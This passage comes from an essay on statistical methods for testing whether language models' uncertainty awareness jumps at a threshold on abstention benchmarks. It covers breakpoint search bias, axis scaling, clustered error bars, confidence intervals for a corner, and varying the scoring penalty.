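In an example from economics, Hansen used 218 years of data to ask whether growth in the United States slows once government debt passes some share of national income. The best corner, chosen after seeing the data, was at 43.8%, with a standard error of 12.1 points, and the improvement over a straight line was 5.66. If he had chosen 43.8% before looking at the data, the usual calculation would give a p-value of about 0.02, which many readers would accept as evidence of a threshold.

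But he had searched for the corner that fitted best, and a search finds some improvement even in pure noise. His test allows for this by generating thousands of artificial data sets from the straight-line fit and repeating the search in each one. The improvement was at least as large as the real one in 15% of them, so 218 observations did not establish a threshold. (The artificial data also reflect how the noise varies from year to year, which may explain part of the difference between the two p-values.)

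If a theory predicts where the breakpoint should be, there is no need to search for it. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* objects to searching for a breakpoint in the relationship between the two traits because no strong theory predicts one. In abstention benchmarks, the scoring rule predicts where the breakpoint should be, but the hypothesis about uncertainty awareness doesn't specify the accuracy at which the jump should occur.

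Plots of model size usually use a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes up the same width. Suppose a score rises by 0.02 for every billion parameters, so that models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters score 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. These points form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one they start almost flat and then climb steeply. A score that instead rises by 0.1 with each doubling looks straight on a logarithmic axis and levels off on an ordinary one.

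*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that a common formula for predicting performance from scale can have an inflection point, where the curve starts bending the other way, when both axes are logarithmic, but never when both are linear. A claim that uncertainty awareness jumps at a certain model size should therefore hold on both kinds of axis. Plotting awareness against accuracy instead of size avoids having to choose a scale for size.

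If a model family's scores are flat, the models may have reached their performance limit, or they may still be too small to reach the point where scores start to change. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that the flat points alone fit both explanations. Flat scores across small models therefore neither rule out a jump at a larger size nor predict one.

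**Error bars can be too small when questions are related.** The calculations above treat each question as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one image or use matched pairs of questions. A model that misreads an image may get all of the related questions wrong. Miller found that on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error that accounts for such groups was 1.9 times the ordinary one. Reaching the precision the ordinary one implied would therefore take about three and a half times as many questions. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one.

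*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a two-point difference in accuracy is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. A sharp bend in the curve that depends on one model scoring two points above a line is therefore weak evidence of a threshold.

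### A test that could find a threshold

The following steps deal with these problems in turn.

1. **Use many models, spread across the range of accuracy.** Several should lie well below the suspected corner, several well above it and several close to it. Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, help because their accuracy changes while their size stays the same. They are not independent of one another, so the test also needs several families and, if possible, more than one training run per size.

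2. **Split the questions at random.** Use one half to measure forced accuracy and the other half to measure the score and AUROC. Keep all the questions about one image in the same half, and calculate standard errors by image.

3. **Fix the prompt and the answer format.** Every model should get the same instructions about abstaining, and the evaluator should count format failures separately from wrong answers. Miller advises against lowering the randomness of a model's replies just to reduce noise, because this can change the behaviour being measured. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores is safer.

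4. **Plot AUROC beside the score.** AUROC should come from the same confidence signal in every model. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, a standard approximation puts its standard error at about 0.015 when AUROC is 0.76, so a jump of 0.1 or more between neighbouring models would be easy to see. Very accurate models make few errors and need more questions to reach this precision.

5. **Compare curve shapes on models left out of the fit.** This prevents a curve with more adjustable numbers from winning merely because it is more flexible.

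6. **Give an interval for the corner.** A single best position says little, as the twelve models above show.

7. **Change the penalty and repeat the analysis.** The evaluator should choose new confidence cutoffs for each penalty, using questions kept aside for that purpose.

#### Comparing the shapes

The simplest candidate for the fifth step is the constant-discrimination curve. Once the penalty is known, its only adjustable number is the AUROC that all the models share. In the four-point example, one model would be enough to set the AUROC, and the other three could then test the curve. Fitting the pair of lines would take all four models, with none left to test the fit.

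Caballero and colleagues provide a more flexible candidate that can bend gently or sharply. With one bend, their formula is

y = A + B·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where x is the size or accuracy and y is the measure of performance. The number d says where the bend is, and f says how gradual it is. As f approaches zero, the bend becomes a corner between two lines on logarithmic axes (after subtracting the constant A). The hypothesis of a sudden jump is therefore partly a claim about f, and only models inside the bend can show how sharp it is. The formula has six adjustable numbers, so a family with three or four sizes can't determine them.

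Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends their formula can fit any smooth curve. They therefore judge it by how well it predicts the results of models trained at larger scales than those used in the fit. On a benchmark of image classification tasks, it made the best predictions in 69% of cases, compared with 14% for the next best of four older formulas. A test of uncertainty awareness should also predict results at larger scales than those used in the fit, and it should leave out whole families at a time. If it leaves out only one size, the sizes on either side show most of how that family behaves.

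A break may be real even if a curve that includes it predicts no better than a smooth curve. *A Reappraisal of Ventilatory Thresholds in Wheelchair Athletes* looked for the exercise intensities at which athletes' breathing changes abruptly, and found that curves with a break fitted no better than curves without one. It suggests that the breaks may not exist or may be too subtle for the method to find. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know how large a jump the test could have detected.

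*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method that Kaplan used to measure changes in the quality of models' output. It handled a similar problem by including some cases with no real difference and others with a known one. The equivalent here would be to simulate models with the same accuracies and number of questions as the real ones, first with a constant AUROC and then with a jump of a chosen size. If the procedure often reports a threshold in the first set or misses the jump in the second, its result on real models means little.

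#### An interval for the corner

The interval has to reflect uncertainty about whether the curve has a corner. Fong and colleagues offer intervals that remain valid when the true curve is smooth. In that case, the interval gives a range for the best-fitting corner but is not evidence that the true curve has one.

In one of their examples, with 236 mothers infected with HIV, higher levels of an antibody were associated with a lower risk of passing on the virus only above 7.4 (interval 5.5 to 8.2) on a logarithmic scale. A smooth curve fitted to the same data also showed a nonlinear relationship, but no particular level at which protection began.

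In simulations by Fong and colleagues, estimates of where a segmented curve bends became precise only slowly as data were added. With 250 observations, the middle half of the estimates spanned 1.0, on a horizontal variable with a standard deviation of 1.6. Doubling the observations reduced that range to 0.65. Each observation was a single yes-or-no outcome, which is much noisier than a benchmark score averaged over many questions, but benchmark plots have far fewer points.

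Locating a threshold is harder if we don't know whether the curve bends or leaps there, and "a sudden jump" in awareness could mean either. *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing* (2022) proves that in this case, no method can guarantee that the error shrinks faster than the inverse cube root of the number of observations. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) shows how to calculate confidence intervals that are valid in both cases.

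### Changing the penalty

If a corner comes from the scoring rule, changing the penalty λ should move it towards the new break-even accuracy, as the second section explained. If models can't recognise their own errors at all, raising λ from 1 to 3 moves the corner by the full 25 percentage points.

For models with some awareness, the best-fitting corner moves in the same direction but less far. Suppose eight models have accuracies from 20% to 90%, spaced 10 points apart, and all have an AUROC of 0.76. The best pair of lines has its corner at 55% when the penalty is 1 and at 66% when the penalty is 3. An evaluator who expected a shift of 25 points might wrongly conclude that the scoring rule explained less than half of the effect. It is better to compare the observed shift with one calculated from the measured AUROC.

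The range of accuracies also matters. In the four-point example, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves the fitted corner only from 50% to 53%. The scores come from the same smooth curves, but with two models on each line, the corner has to lie between the two middle models. A gap in the data could therefore make the corner look fixed. For models between 30% and 70% accuracy, penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 would work better because their break-even accuracies (33%, 50% and 67%) all fall within that range.

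A real change in awareness, by contrast, would make the score jump at the same accuracy under different penalties. Suppose AUROC jumped from 0.60 to 0.80 at an accuracy of 60%. The score at that accuracy would then jump from 0.21 to 0.34 with a penalty of 1, and from 0.00 to 0.16 with a penalty of 3.

If the prompt states the penalty, the model may answer differently or report different confidence, so the evaluator has to measure AUROC again for each penalty. If AUROC rose abruptly at the same accuracy under every penalty and in several model families, that would be good evidence that the change is in the models. If it rose abruptly under only one penalty, the wording of the prompt would be a more likely cause.
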